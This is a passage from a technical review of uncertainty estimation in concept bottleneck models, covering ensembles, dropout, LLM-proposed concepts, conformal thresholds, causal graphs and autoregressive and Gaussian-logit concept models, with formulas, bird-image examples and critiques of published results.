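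Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the entropy split to five independently trained concept predictors on CUB. For a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird, the five gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The average of 0.52 mostly reflects disagreement between the predictors rather than ambiguity in the image, since model uncertainty makes up about 0.68 of the total of 1 bit. The ensemble misclassified the bird as a Shiny Cowbird, another dark species. Fixing "grey legs" at 0.52 for all five predictors reduced the model uncertainty of the species prediction by about 0.26 bits, so this one concept accounted for a good part of that uncertainty.

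Across the test set, the model uncertainty of the species prediction correlated at about −0.46 with whether the prediction was correct. Averaging the five predictors also raised species accuracy from 70.7% to 77.6%, a larger gain than the one from ProbCBM's Gaussians.

The entropy split holds for any set of predictions, but its interpretation depends on the members being representative of the posterior. Members trained on the same labels can share a mistake. On CUB, for example, all five predictors may confidently infer the color of a bird's legs from its head. Both parts of the entropy would then be small even though the legs are covered.

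### Monte Carlo dropout with rounded concepts

Training five large networks takes a lot of compute, whereas Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) treats each random pattern of switched-off units as a sample from an approximate posterior. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, describes the patterns as an implicit ensemble whose members share most of their parameters.

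Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, used dropout to pass uncertainty to the label predictor without leakage. They ran the concept predictor repeatedly with dropout, rounded each concept to 0 or 1 in each run, and averaged the rounded values. If 70 of 100 runs give "yellow belly", the label predictor receives 0.7 for that concept. They compared this method with ordinary hard and soft bottlenecks and with dropout averaged without rounding. The label predictor was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which can use any pattern in the concept values without further training.

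| Data | Hard | Soft | Dropout, rounded | Dropout, not rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points whose concept is unrelated to the label | 49.5% | 85.6% | 49.7% | 83.7% |
| Odd or even digits, with concepts for two digits that never occur | 50.5% | 67.3% | 50.2% | 64.9% |
| Points whose concept is undecidable for one of two labels | 51.9% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 99.3% |

In the first two datasets, label accuracy above 50% indicates leakage. Rounding removes the leakage, whereas averaging the unrounded probabilities hardly reduces it. In the third dataset, the points with one of the labels lie where the two concept values overlap, so a model that measures its own uncertainty can identify that label. Rounded dropout does this well, but a hard bottleneck can't do it.

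Lockhart and colleagues count the 95.2% as a success, but under a strict definition it is also leakage. The concept's value is almost useless for predicting the label (51.9%), and the information about the label comes from the concept predictor's uncertainty.

Rounding also removes the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. Every rounded prediction has an entropy of 0, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as model uncertainty. But the overlapping points are ambiguous, and more training data would not separate them.

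The theoretical support for dropout comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2016), who showed that a network with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of an unknown function. This result does not bound the error for a particular network, and the spread depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. Experiments on small artificial tasks found no leakage, but the method does not rule it out, because an average over many rounded runs can still take many values and so could encode extra information.

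A follow-up, *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022), lets the model withhold its concepts when its concept predictions are uncertain. The concept predictor also predicts the label directly, and the model uses that prediction if no concept reaches a probability of 0.75. Such predictions bypass the bottleneck and come without an explanation. The rule suits digits, where exactly one concept is true, but among the 112 concepts used for birds at least one will nearly always reach 0.75, however uncertain the others are.

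### Which concepts belong in the bottleneck

A designer can also be uncertain about which concepts the model should use. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) places a posterior on the set of concepts. Its method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list of concepts, usually four to ten, as inputs to a logistic regression. A large language model (LLM) proposes new concepts as yes-or-no questions and answers them for every example.

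The method revises the list one concept at a time. It removes a concept, splits the training data at random into two parts, and gives the LLM a summary of what predicts the label in the first part. The LLM suggests replacements. The second part, with labels $y_B$, then decides whether a candidate list $c'$ replaces the current list $c$. In the simplest version, the probability of acceptance is

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y_B \mid y_A, c', X)}{p(y_B \mid y_A, c, X)}\right\},$$

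where $y_A$ are the labels in the first part and $X$ the inputs. If the candidate list makes the held-out labels $e$ times less likely, for example, the method still accepts it with a probability of $1/e$, or 0.37. Occasional steps of this kind are what make the visited lists a sample from a posterior instead of a search for a single best list.

Splitting the data is a compromise between giving the LLM none of it and giving it all. With none, the LLM would suggest mostly irrelevant concepts. With all of it, the suggestions would count as draws from the posterior, so the acceptance ratio would always be 1 and the method would accept every suggestion, including bad ones.

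Feng and colleagues tested BC-LLM on 37 tasks built from CUB, each requiring the model to distinguish the species within one bird family. They didn't tell the LLM that the labels were species. BC-LLM reached an accuracy of 68.0%, against 65.8% for a CBM with CUB's human-annotated attributes and 66.4% for an image network without concepts, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Given a species from outside the training set, a model should spread its predictions evenly over the known species. BC-LLM spread them more evenly than the other CBMs did, but less evenly than the network without concepts.

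In a simulation on hospital notes, the true concepts were known, such as whether the patient smokes or is unemployed. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the simulated outcome as well as a model that used the true concepts. Its posterior remained spread over several phrasings of the smoking question, which is reasonable because the phrasings fit the data about equally well. In a real task, BC-LLM added concepts from notes to a hospital's model of readmission after heart failure. The AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, rose from 0.60 to 0.64 on 500 patients. Four clinicians gave BC-LLM's concepts an average relevance rating of 2.5 out of 3, and gave the other methods' concepts 2.1 or less.

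Feng and colleagues prove that the method finds the concepts that best predict the label, given the LLM's answers, even if the LLM's suggestions are poor or inconsistent. The theorem assumes independent examples from one distribution, some regularity conditions, an unlimited number of examples, and a sampling process that has run until it settles. The experiments used five rounds, or about twenty lists with four concepts, and Feng and colleagues recommend more rounds for measuring uncertainty about the concepts. If the LLM regularly records former smokers as smokers, more data will not reveal the mistake.

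A similar regression can explain a network that has no bottleneck. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, estimate how much each concept contributes to a trained network's output by regressing the output on concept scores. Their method, U-ACE, first estimates the noise in each score, which is large if the network doesn't encode the concept or the image doesn't show it clearly. A Gaussian prior then pulls the weights of noisy concepts toward zero. In a simplified case with many input dimensions, the estimated importance of concept $k$ is

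$$v_k = \frac{u_k^{\top} w}{u_k^{\top} u_k + \lambda \sigma_k^2},$$

where $w$ is the direction that determines the output, $u_k$ the average direction of the concept, $\sigma_k^2$ its noise, and $\lambda$ the strength of the prior. Without the noise term, irrelevant concepts get random importance scores. Piratla and colleagues prove that the chance of ranking the one relevant concept first then falls exponentially as irrelevant concepts join the list. The proof assumes a linear model and Gaussian noise of known size. In practice U-ACE derives the noise from how well the network's features reproduce CLIP's concept scores, so a concept that CLIP misjudges gets a misleading error bar.

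### Probability intervals and recommended actions

A credal set is a set of probabilities that a model treats as possible, for example everything between 0.6 and 0.8. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* introduces CREDENCE, a text CBM with five prediction heads that share one language encoder. The interval for a concept runs from the lowest to the highest of the five predictions. If all five heads predict 0.5, the interval has zero width. The interval therefore reflects only model uncertainty, and a separate output has to estimate ambiguity.

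The label predictor is linear, so the intervals carry over to the label exactly. Let $q_k$ be the midpoint of the interval for concept $k$ and $r_k$ half its width. With weight $W_{jk}$ for concept $k$ and label $j$, and bias $b_j$, the lowest and highest possible logits for the label are

$$b_j + \sum_k W_{jk}\, q_k \;\pm\; \sum_k |W_{jk}|\, r_k .$$ The guarantee is that any concept probabilities inside the intervals lead to a logit inside these bounds. Nothing ensures that the true probability lies inside the interval, however, and it will not if all five heads make the same mistake. The heads share an encoder, so this can easily happen. For its ordinary predictions, CREDENCE averages the heads before predicting the label, which also discards the link between concepts that their disagreement could provide.

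The main test uses restaurant reviews with four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Annotators could mark a concept as "unknown", and did so in 52% of cases. CREDENCE's model uncertainty had a correlation of 0.29 with prediction errors, against 0.19 for an ordinary five-member ensemble and 0.17 for dropout. Its ambiguity output had a correlation of 0.79 with the rate of "unknown" answers, against 0.36 for the best baseline. But this output was trained on the annotators' answers, and without them its correlation fell to 0.36, the same as the best baseline, so this improvement comes from the extra labels and not from the intervals.

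CREDENCE recommends one of four actions, depending on whether each kind of uncertainty is above or below its median.

| Model uncertainty | Ambiguity | Recommended action | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| High | High | Decline to answer | 65.3% |

Model uncertainty picks out the reviews that the model gets wrong, but ambiguity does not, since accuracy is higher for the ambiguous reviews in both comparisons. A person who checked the ambiguous reviews would therefore spend time on the group where the model makes the fewest mistakes. One likely reason is that "unknown" often means that the review doesn't mention the concept, which is more like a covered leg than a subject of dispute. For example, the review "Disappointing." doesn't mention food or service but is plainly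 negative.

The results on user corrections are less clear. On the restaurant reviews, correcting the most ambiguous concepts raised label accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, and correcting those with the most model uncertainty raised it by 6.4. Each correction reportedly replaced the top five concepts, but this dataset has only four, so both strategies should have replaced all of them and gained the same. On film reviews, which have 20 concepts, the gains were 19.1 and 2.1 points. The ambiguity output had no human disagreement to learn from on that dataset, so its advantage there can't come from identifying concepts people dispute.

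### Conformal thresholds for concepts from a language model

Conformal methods make few assumptions about the model. They use held-out calibration data to set a threshold that keeps a loss below a chosen level, on average, for new data. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) applies this to concept labels that no human has checked. GPT-3 lists candidate concepts for each class, and an object detector searches every image for them and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The method labels each image with the concepts whose confidence is at least the threshold, $1 - \lambda$.

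Three losses judge the resulting set of concepts. One is low if the concepts match the image much better than those of other classes do, the next if they cover the range of candidates for the class, and the last if they don't repeat each other. For each loss, Li and Huai choose the smallest $\lambda$ whose average loss $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ on $n$ calibration images satisfies

$$\hat R_n(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n},$$

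and then use the largest of the three values. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and 1,000 images, the average has to be at most 0.1992. The small margin accounts for the finite calibration set. The theorem states that the expected loss on a new image is then at most $\alpha$.

The key assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally likely. Images drawn at random from one collection satisfy it. It fails under distribution shift, for instance if the calibration photographs show birds in daylight and the new ones show birds at dusk. The same confidence score from the detector may then correspond to a different accuracy, and the bound no longer applies. Even without a shift, the bound applies only to the average loss over images, so the loss for a rare species can be far higher.

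The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the concept labels are correct, because none of the losses measures whether a concept is present in the image. If the detector assigns high confidence to yellow eyes that aren't in the image, the false label can remain in a set that meets all three targets.

The first loss also has a problem. The published formula divides the similarity between the image and its own concepts by the summed similarity to the concepts of all other classes, and subtracts the result from 1. If ten classes have equally many concepts, all about equally similar to the image, keeping every concept of the right class gives a loss of $1 - 1/9$, or 0.89. With 200 bird species, the loss is 0.995. Both exceed Li and Huai's target of 0.7. When no threshold reaches the target, their procedure keeps everything the detector found, and the bound can fail. They report a loss of 0.68 on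 CIFAR-10, so the experiments may have used a different normalization.

Li and Huai's check of the theorem adds little, because they measured the losses on the same calibration images the procedure had used to choose a threshold that met the targets. The practical gains are modest. Accuracy on CUB was 75.5%, against 74.4% and 63.4% for two earlier models that used concepts from GPT-3. Accuracy on the worst-classified species rose from 20% to 25% after they added training images with pasted-in examples of rare concepts.

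### Changing only the uncertainty

A separate uncertainty value is useful to a model only if the model predicts better with it than with the concept probabilities alone. *ReCBM*, from August 2026, comes closest to testing this. For each concept, it predicts a Beta distribution, a distribution over probabilities with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. The mean is $a/(a+b)$, and in the usual form of this approach the uncertainty is $u = 2/(a+b)$. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both give a probability of 0.5, but their uncertainties are 1 and 0.02. In principle, $u$ could distinguish an unfamiliar leg from a covered one. But ReCBM's training also pushes $u$ toward 1 for wrong predictions and toward 0 for right ones, so $u$ estimates the chance of an error, whatever its cause.

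ReCBM multiplies the evidence that concept $i$ passes to related concepts by

$$s_i = (1 - u_i)\,\sigma(b_s - \gamma_s v_i),$$

where $v_i$ measures how far the concept departs from what its related concepts suggest, and $b_s$ and $\gamma_s$ are learned constants. At $u_i = 1$ the concept has no influence on others, and it also becomes more open to correction by them.

In one test, the experimenters flipped half of the concept predictions and then set $u$ to 1 for a growing share of the flipped ones, leaving all probabilities unchanged. Both concept and label accuracy improved, although the model never received a correct value. In a variant described in an appendix, they also set $u$ to 0 for some predictions that the flip had made correct. The experimenters knew which predictions they had flipped in both versions, so the test shows that ReCBM can use accurate information about reliability,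 for example from a user who can tell that a concept is wrong but doesn't know the correct value. It doesn't show that the model's own uncertainty values are accurate enough to have this effect.

Another test changed a few concepts to push the prediction toward a particular wrong label, and marked the same changes as either certain or uncertain. On CUB, five changes produced that label in 80% of cases when marked as certain and in 30% when marked as uncertain. On images of white blood cells with 24 concepts, the corresponding rates were 97% and 21% for three changes, and nearly 100% and 85% for five. A high $u$ therefore reduces the effect of a wrong value without eliminating it. ReCBM offers no formal guarantee, and a wrong concept with low uncertainty can still distort neighboring concepts unless enough of them contradict it.

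*Tell Me How Sure You Are* tests language models that must name an image's class from a list of concepts, with or without a note of how certain each concept is. On small subsets of CUB, human certainty ratings ("guessing", "probably", "definitely") raised the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by 2 to 8 percentage points. On a dataset of scenes, certainty scores from a vision model raised it by 6 to 26 points with ten concepts per image. Scores assigned to the wrong concepts helped much less, so the benefit depends on the values and not just on the presence of numbers.

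But the language models without this information received only a list of the concepts present, without probabilities. The comparison therefore resembles one between a hard and a soft bottleneck, and a single probability per concept might have given the same benefit. To show that model uncertainty gives a further benefit, an experiment would have to compare a label predictor that receives only concept probabilities with one that also receives the disagreement among ensemble members.

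## Dependence among concepts and autoregressive models

Most of the methods described so far estimate the uncertainty of each concept but don't link the concepts. Confirming that a bird has a yellow breast can make a yellow belly more likely only if the model represents how the two concepts depend on each other given the photograph. This dependence is different from how often yellow breasts and yellow bellies occur together across all photographs.

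### What remains once the model has seen the image

Research on multi-label classification, where an input can have several labels at once, distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Marginal dependence ignores the input and means that $p(c_i, c_j) \neq p(c_i)\,p(c_j)$. Conditional dependence takes the input into account and means that $p(c_i, c_j \mid x) \neq p(c_i \mid x)\,p(c_j \mid x)$. With $p_i(x)$ for the probability of concept $i$ given the image, a standard identity connects the two:

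$$\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_i(x),\, p_j(x)\big)}_{\text{predictions vary together}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j \mid x)\big]}_{\text{dependence given the image}} .$$

In a dataset where half of the birds are yellow all over, the other half are black all over, and every photograph is clear, breast and belly colors always match, but both can be read from the photograph. All of their covariance is therefore in the first term, which a standard CBM can reproduce. The model sets only the second term to zero, which is correct for this dataset.

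The second term can be large only where the predictions are uncertain, because

$$|\mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j \mid x)| \le \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)} .$$

If two concepts each have a probability of 0.6, their covariance can reach 0.24. At 0.99 it can't exceed 0.01, and at 1 it is zero. A correction to which the model assigned a very low probability can still shift other concepts a great deal, but such corrections are rare under the model's predicted distribution.

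*Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes* (2015) argues for modeling conditional dependence because a classifier has access to the input when it predicts. It notes that conditional dependence takes a lot of computation to measure. The naive method is to train one classifier for every pair of labels, which would mean 6,216 classifiers for the 112 bird concepts. The paper also reports that several researchers had begun to doubt whether more effort on modeling dependence improves predictions.

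### Where the dependence comes from

Concepts often depend on each other because they have a common cause. In Park's example, three of four people with earrings also wear a necklace, but only one of four people without earrings does. Neither causes the other, since both are typical of someone who has dressed up. Among dressed-up people, three quarters wear a necklace whether or not they wear earrings. The two concepts are therefore dependent only while the model is uncertain whether the person is dressed up. In the example of the half-hidden warbler, the common cause is the species.

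Concepts can also exclude each other. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal, which has fur or scales but not both. A model that predicts the two independently gives some probability to an animal with both. Suppose a bird's legs have exactly one color, and the model gives buff 0.40, grey 0.35 and black 0.25. Under the product rule, the probability of exactly one color is only 0.45, and the other 0.55 goes to legs with no color or several.

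The annotation process can also make concepts dependent. CUB's concept labels depend only on the species, so any dependence among them given the photograph comes from uncertainty about the species, even for concepts as unrelated as bill shape and leg color. CLIP's labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may be dependent because, if CLIP misclassifies a truck as a ship, it may also mislabel several ship-related concepts.

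The benefit of modeling dependence also varies with the measure of success. For the legs above, predicting "no color" always gets exactly one of the three concepts wrong. Predicting "buff" gets none wrong with probability 0.4 and two wrong with probability 0.6, which is 1.2 errors on average. "No color" therefore has the lower expected error per concept, although it never gets all three right. *Efficient Monte Carlo Methods for Multi-Dimensional Learning with Classifier Chains* (2012) notes that a model can minimize the error per label by considering each label separately, so modeling dependence doesn't help on that measure. *Learning Gradient Boosted Multi-label Classification Rules* (2020) likewise says that joint prediction is crucial for getting all labels right at once, but that separate predictions should suffice for the error per label on most datasets. Models of dependence should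 therefore be judged mainly on whether they predict whole concept vectors correctly and on how they respond to corrections.

### Learning that a breast is yellow and painting it yellow

Take a photograph for which a model gives "yellow breast" a probability of 0.4. It gives "yellow belly" 0.9 if the breast is yellow and 0.1 if it is not. Before any correction, the probability of a yellow belly is

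$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42 .$$

If a user looks at the bird and reports a yellow breast, the probability of a yellow belly should rise from 0.42 to 0.9. If someone instead paints the breast yellow, the belly doesn't change, so the probability that it is yellow should remain 0.42.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality separates these cases, as De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain. An observational question asks what to expect of one variable after seeing the value of another. An interventional question asks what to expect after setting that value from outside, which Pearl writes as $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$. Let $z$ be the species, and suppose that it is the only link between breast and belly. Then

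$$p(\text{belly} \mid x, \text{breast}) = \sum_z p(\text{belly} \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x, \text{breast}),$$

$$p(\text{belly} \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{breast})) = \sum_z p(\text{belly} \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x).$$

A user's report that a bird has a yellow breast changes the probabilities of its species, whereas painting the breast yellow does not. In the CBM literature, "intervention" usually means such a report, although the word suggests a physical change like painting.

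Models that link concepts through a joint distribution treat a correction to one concept as evidence about the others. Vandenhirtz and colleagues condition a Gaussian distribution on the corrected logits, and Park applies Bayes' rule. Havasi and colleagues state that they consider only the statistical setting and that their model does not capture causal relationships.

With this approach, a true correction to one concept can make the prediction of another wrong. The yellow-breasted chat, a North American songbird, has a yellow breast and a white belly. Suppose the model assigns the probabilities above to a photograph of a chat. It gives a yellow belly a probability of 0.42, so it correctly predicts that the belly isn't yellow. When the user confirms that the breast is yellow, that probability rises to 0.9 and the prediction becomes wrong. The negative log-likelihood of the belly's true value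 rises from 0.54 to 2.30.

The update is still right on average. If the model's probabilities are accurate, nine of ten yellow-breasted birds that look like this have yellow bellies, and the average loss across all ten falls from 0.84 to 0.33. The user can fix the exception with one more correction. But this improvement depends on exceptions being as rare in use as they were in training.

### Causal concept models

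De Felice and colleagues trained models on images of colored digits in which all odd digits were green, then tested them on images in which all even digits were green. The task was to tell odd from even, with the digit and its color as concepts. Every model learned the false link between color and parity. After a simulated user corrected the digit, their model, C²BM, reached about 90% accuracy and improved more than the other concept models. Those models still used color as an input to the label prediction, so it could still push the prediction toward the wrong answer.

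C²BM arranges the concepts and the label in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. It predicts each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that a neural network computes from the image. An algorithm first derives a graph from the concept labels. A language model with access to retrieved documents then orients or deletes the arrows that the data do not determine. For the colored digits, the algorithm found the false link between color and parity. The language model protected C²BM from this pattern by removing the link, using knowledge from outside C²BM's training data.

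Such graphs can still contain many mistakes. On a protein signaling benchmark with 17 true arrows, the language model reduced the number of incorrect arrows from 17 to 7. On a weather benchmark with 66 true arrows, the number of incorrect arrows stayed at 22.

In C²BM, correcting a concept changes only that concept's effects. De Felice and colleagues consider this an advantage over the stochastic CBM, which can change a concept because of a spurious correlation. However, this restriction also discards valid evidence. If a doctor reports that a patient has lung cancer, the patient is more likely to be a smoker, but a graph with an arrow from smoking to cancer leaves the smoking prediction unchanged. Similarly, a correct graph for birds would have no arrow between breast color and belly color, since neither causes the other. Unless the graph also included their common cause, correcting one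 would not change the other, as in the standard CBM.

*Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) separates two operations that C²BM treats as one. A ground-truth intervention is the usual correction by a user, and a do-intervention sets a variable to any chosen value and removes the arrows that lead into it. Both affect only variables further down the graph. On CelebA, seven ground-truth interventions raised accuracy on the uncorrected variables by about 15 percentage points.

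Do-interventions are useful for checking what the model relies on. By fixing every variable on the paths between two concepts, a user can stop one from influencing the other. On CelebA this removed the entire effect in the causal model, while 98% of it remained in a standard CBM. The causal model's result follows from its architecture, because a do-intervention deletes the arrows into the variables it fixes. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that the learned graph represents the model's inference and not necessarily the process that generated the data. When they asked what would change if one person wore lipstick, the model also switched "heavy makeup" and "attractive" from absent to present.

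Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, show why a faithful causal answer is hard to compute for a given image. It requires knowing how likely the image would be if someone had changed the attributes, such as color or shape. In the simple case where the attributes are the only direct causes of the image, that factor cancels, and for a change to attribute $j$

$$p^{\mathrm{do}_j}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p^{\mathrm{do}_j}(a)}{p(a)}\; p(a \mid x),$$

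where $a$ is the full set of attribute values. A causal graph supplies the ratio and a neural network supplies the last factor. Because this simple case rarely holds, Chen and Zhao instead multiply the network's prediction by the graph's prediction, with a weight that balances the two.

In tests on five datasets, all models performed similarly on familiar inputs, but the method did much better than the others on altered images, adversarial images and images with shifted correlations. The image network is least reliable on such images, so a separate source of information about the attributes is most useful there, and part of the gain might also appear with a graph whose arrows aren't causal. The method assumes that the graph is known, that the variables have no hidden common causes, and that the label doesn't cause any attribute. Bird classification violates the last assumption, because a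 bird's species largely determines its plumage.

Comparisons between causal models and others depend on how corrections are chosen. De Felice and colleagues simulate a user who corrects concepts in order from causes to effects, the direction in which C²BM passes corrections on. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) avoids correcting both a concept and its direct cause in causal models, but corrects concepts at random in other models. When a user only reports what a photograph shows, conditioning on that evidence is more natural than intervening on a causal graph. A causal graph is worth its extra assumptions if correlations are likely to change or if the user wants to know what an action would do.

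### A chain of concept predictors

The autoregressive CBM of Havasi and colleagues was an early attempt to make concepts depend on each other. It uses the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution:

$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{C} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}) .$$

Unlike the standard CBM, which predicts each concept from the input alone, the autoregressive model also conditions on the earlier concepts, so it can in principle represent any dependence among them, including mutual exclusion. The design comes from classifier chains, a multi-label classification method in which each classifier receives the previous labels as extra inputs.

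Each concept has its own small two-layer network, with 50 hidden units on CUB. This network takes as input the output of a shared image network and the values of all earlier concepts, which are the true values during training. At test time the model draws a value for each concept in turn and passes it to the later networks. It repeats this 200 times and averages the label predictions. A wrong value early in the chain can cause errors in later predictions, a problem that *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (2019) analyzes as error propagation. Averaging over many draws makes the label prediction less dependent on any single early value.

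The bottleneck is hard, and the label predictor is trained separately, on the true concepts. According to Vandenhirtz and colleagues, this is because sampling from the chain is too slow to do throughout joint training. One benefit of separate training is that the label predictor learns from the same kind of input it receives once a user has corrected every concept. Separate training also does not reward the concept predictor for encoding extra information about the label in its outputs. Havasi and colleagues also propose a side channel for information that the given concepts lack.

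### Corrections that have to travel backward

Let the chain predict the breast first and then the belly, with the probabilities from above. If the user confirms a yellow breast, the belly network receives that value and returns 0.9. If the user confirms a yellow belly instead, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{breast} \mid x, \text{belly}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.42} \approx 0.86 .$$

Simple forward sampling misses this because it runs the breast network before setting the belly to yellow, so it still draws the breast with probability 0.4.

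Havasi and colleagues solve the problem with importance sampling. They draw concept vectors in the forward direction, insert the user's values where they belong, and weight each vector by how well it explains them. If $S$ is the set of corrected concepts and $c_k'$ the true value of concept $k$, the weight of sample $m$ is

$$w_m = \prod_{k \in S} p\big(c_k' \mid x,\, c_1^{(m)}, \dots, c_{k-1}^{(m)}\big), \qquad p(y \mid x, c_S') \approx \frac{\sum_m w_m\, p(y \mid c^{(m)})}{\sum_m w_m} .$$

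Of 200 samples, about 80 will have a yellow breast, and each of these gets a weight of 0.9 because a yellow belly is likely for such a bird. The other 120 each get a weight of 0.1. The yellow-breasted samples account for 72 of the total weight of 84, a share of 0.86, the correct answer.

The method works less well when the model is confidently wrong, and these mistakes are among those a user most needs to correct. Suppose the model gives a yellow breast a probability of only 0.01, and the user confirms that the belly, throat and flanks are yellow. If each of these parts depends only on the breast, and is yellow with probability 0.9 when the breast is yellow and 0.1 when it isn't, the probability of a yellow breast rises to 0.88. But in about 13% of runs, none of the 200 samples includes a yellow breast, and the estimate is 0 because reweighting the samples can't add a value that none of them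 contains.

### Results on birds and hospital patients

Havasi and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. The MIMIC-III task was to predict an early warning score between 0 and 15 from 13 measurements per time step. The 22 concepts, such as "mild fever" and "severe hypotension", come from five vital signs, and each adds one to three points to the score. Havasi and colleagues generated the concept labels artificially, with gradual transitions between severity levels, so even an ideal model would often be wrong near a boundary.

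Here, concept accuracy is the share of cases in which every concept is correct at once.

| Model | MIMIC-III, all concepts | MIMIC-III, label | CUB, all concepts | CUB, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, trained independently | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, trained jointly (concept weight 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

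On CUB, the chain raised the share of entirely correct concept vectors from 68.0% to 81.4%. CUB's concept labels are assigned by species, which makes this easier because a few concepts narrow down the species and nearly determine the rest. On MIMIC-III, where the labels vary between cases, the gain was 2.3 percentage points.

Some of the improvement on CUB may come from sources other than modeling dependence. The independently trained soft model and the hard model both predict concepts separately and fit them with the same objective, yet their concept accuracies differ by 20 points. The hard model trained for 150 epochs and the soft one for 60, so the training settings had a large effect. The autoregressive model trained for 200 epochs and also had a small extra nonlinear network for each concept. A fairer baseline would have had the same extra networks and training time but no access to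 earlier concepts.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues later ran the model with ten random seeds. On CUB, its accuracy per concept was 95.3%, compared with 95.0% for the hard CBM, and its label accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 67.7%. On CIFAR-10, both accuracies were slightly lower than the hard CBM's. The small change per concept is expected, since predicting each concept separately can already minimize that error.

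The chain rule holds for any order of the concepts, so the order doesn't matter in theory, but in practice each order gives the networks different functions to learn. *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning* (2016) describes sensitivity to the order as one of the main difficulties of classifier chains. A common remedy is to average several chains. Havasi and colleagues tested only one alternative order, training a second model with the order reversed so that the first corrections concerned the last concepts. Corrections remained effective on both datasets, which confirms that the weights carry information backward. On CUB, a small difference between the two orders appeared after ten groups of corrections. It persisted with 1,000 samples instead of 200, so they suspect that one order is easier to learn.

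The main practical drawback is speed. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that a pass over the CUB test set took 15 times as long as with a standard CBM, although a training epoch took about the same time for both. During training the true values of all earlier concepts are available, but at test time each of the 112 networks can run only after the earlier values have been drawn. Havasi and colleagues' own approximate timings show slower training too, at 83 seconds per epoch against 51 for the hard CBM on CUB, and 173 against 27 on MIMIC-III, where the rest of the model is small. If a user corrects concepts one at a time, the model also has to sample again after every correction.

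## Gaussian logits with a learned covariance

The stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues gives all the logits one joint Gaussian distribution, which avoids the autoregressive chain's slow sequential sampling. The covariance matrix links the concepts, so a single draw gives related values for all of them, and a correction changes the remaining concepts through a matrix formula. The formula takes a logit as input, but a user only answers "yes" or "no", so SCBM needs a rule for turning the answer into a logit. This rule largely determines how much a correction changes the other concepts, and is the most debatable part of the model.

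### Correlated logits, separate coin tosses

For an image $x$, the concept predictor supplies a vector of means $\mu(x)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$. The model then draws concepts in two stages:

$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)), \qquad c_i \mid \eta \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\sigma(\eta_i)).$$

The first stage draws a logit for every concept. The second stage samples each concept independently given the logits, setting it to 1 with probability $\sigma(\eta_i)$. The concepts are still dependent given only the image, because their logits are correlated. Monteiro and colleagues had used correlated Gaussian logits in 2020 for image segmentation, where neighboring pixels usually belong to the same region.

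A covariance matrix must be positive definite, which means that every weighted sum of the logits has a positive variance. A network that produced the entries one by one could easily violate this, so SCBM uses the Cholesky factor instead, a lower triangular matrix $L$ with $\Sigma = LL^{\top}$. Any such $L$ with a positive diagonal gives a valid covariance. Let the logits for the half-hidden warbler's breast and belly both have mean −0.5 and variance 1, with a covariance of 0.8. Then

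$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \eta_{\text{breast}} = -0.5 + \epsilon_1, \qquad \eta_{\text{belly}} = -0.5 + 0.8\,\epsilon_1 + 0.6\,\epsilon_2,$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The logits are correlated because both contain $\epsilon_1$. This form also makes training possible. All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in $\mu$ or $L$ would alter the loss, a method known as the reparameterization trick.

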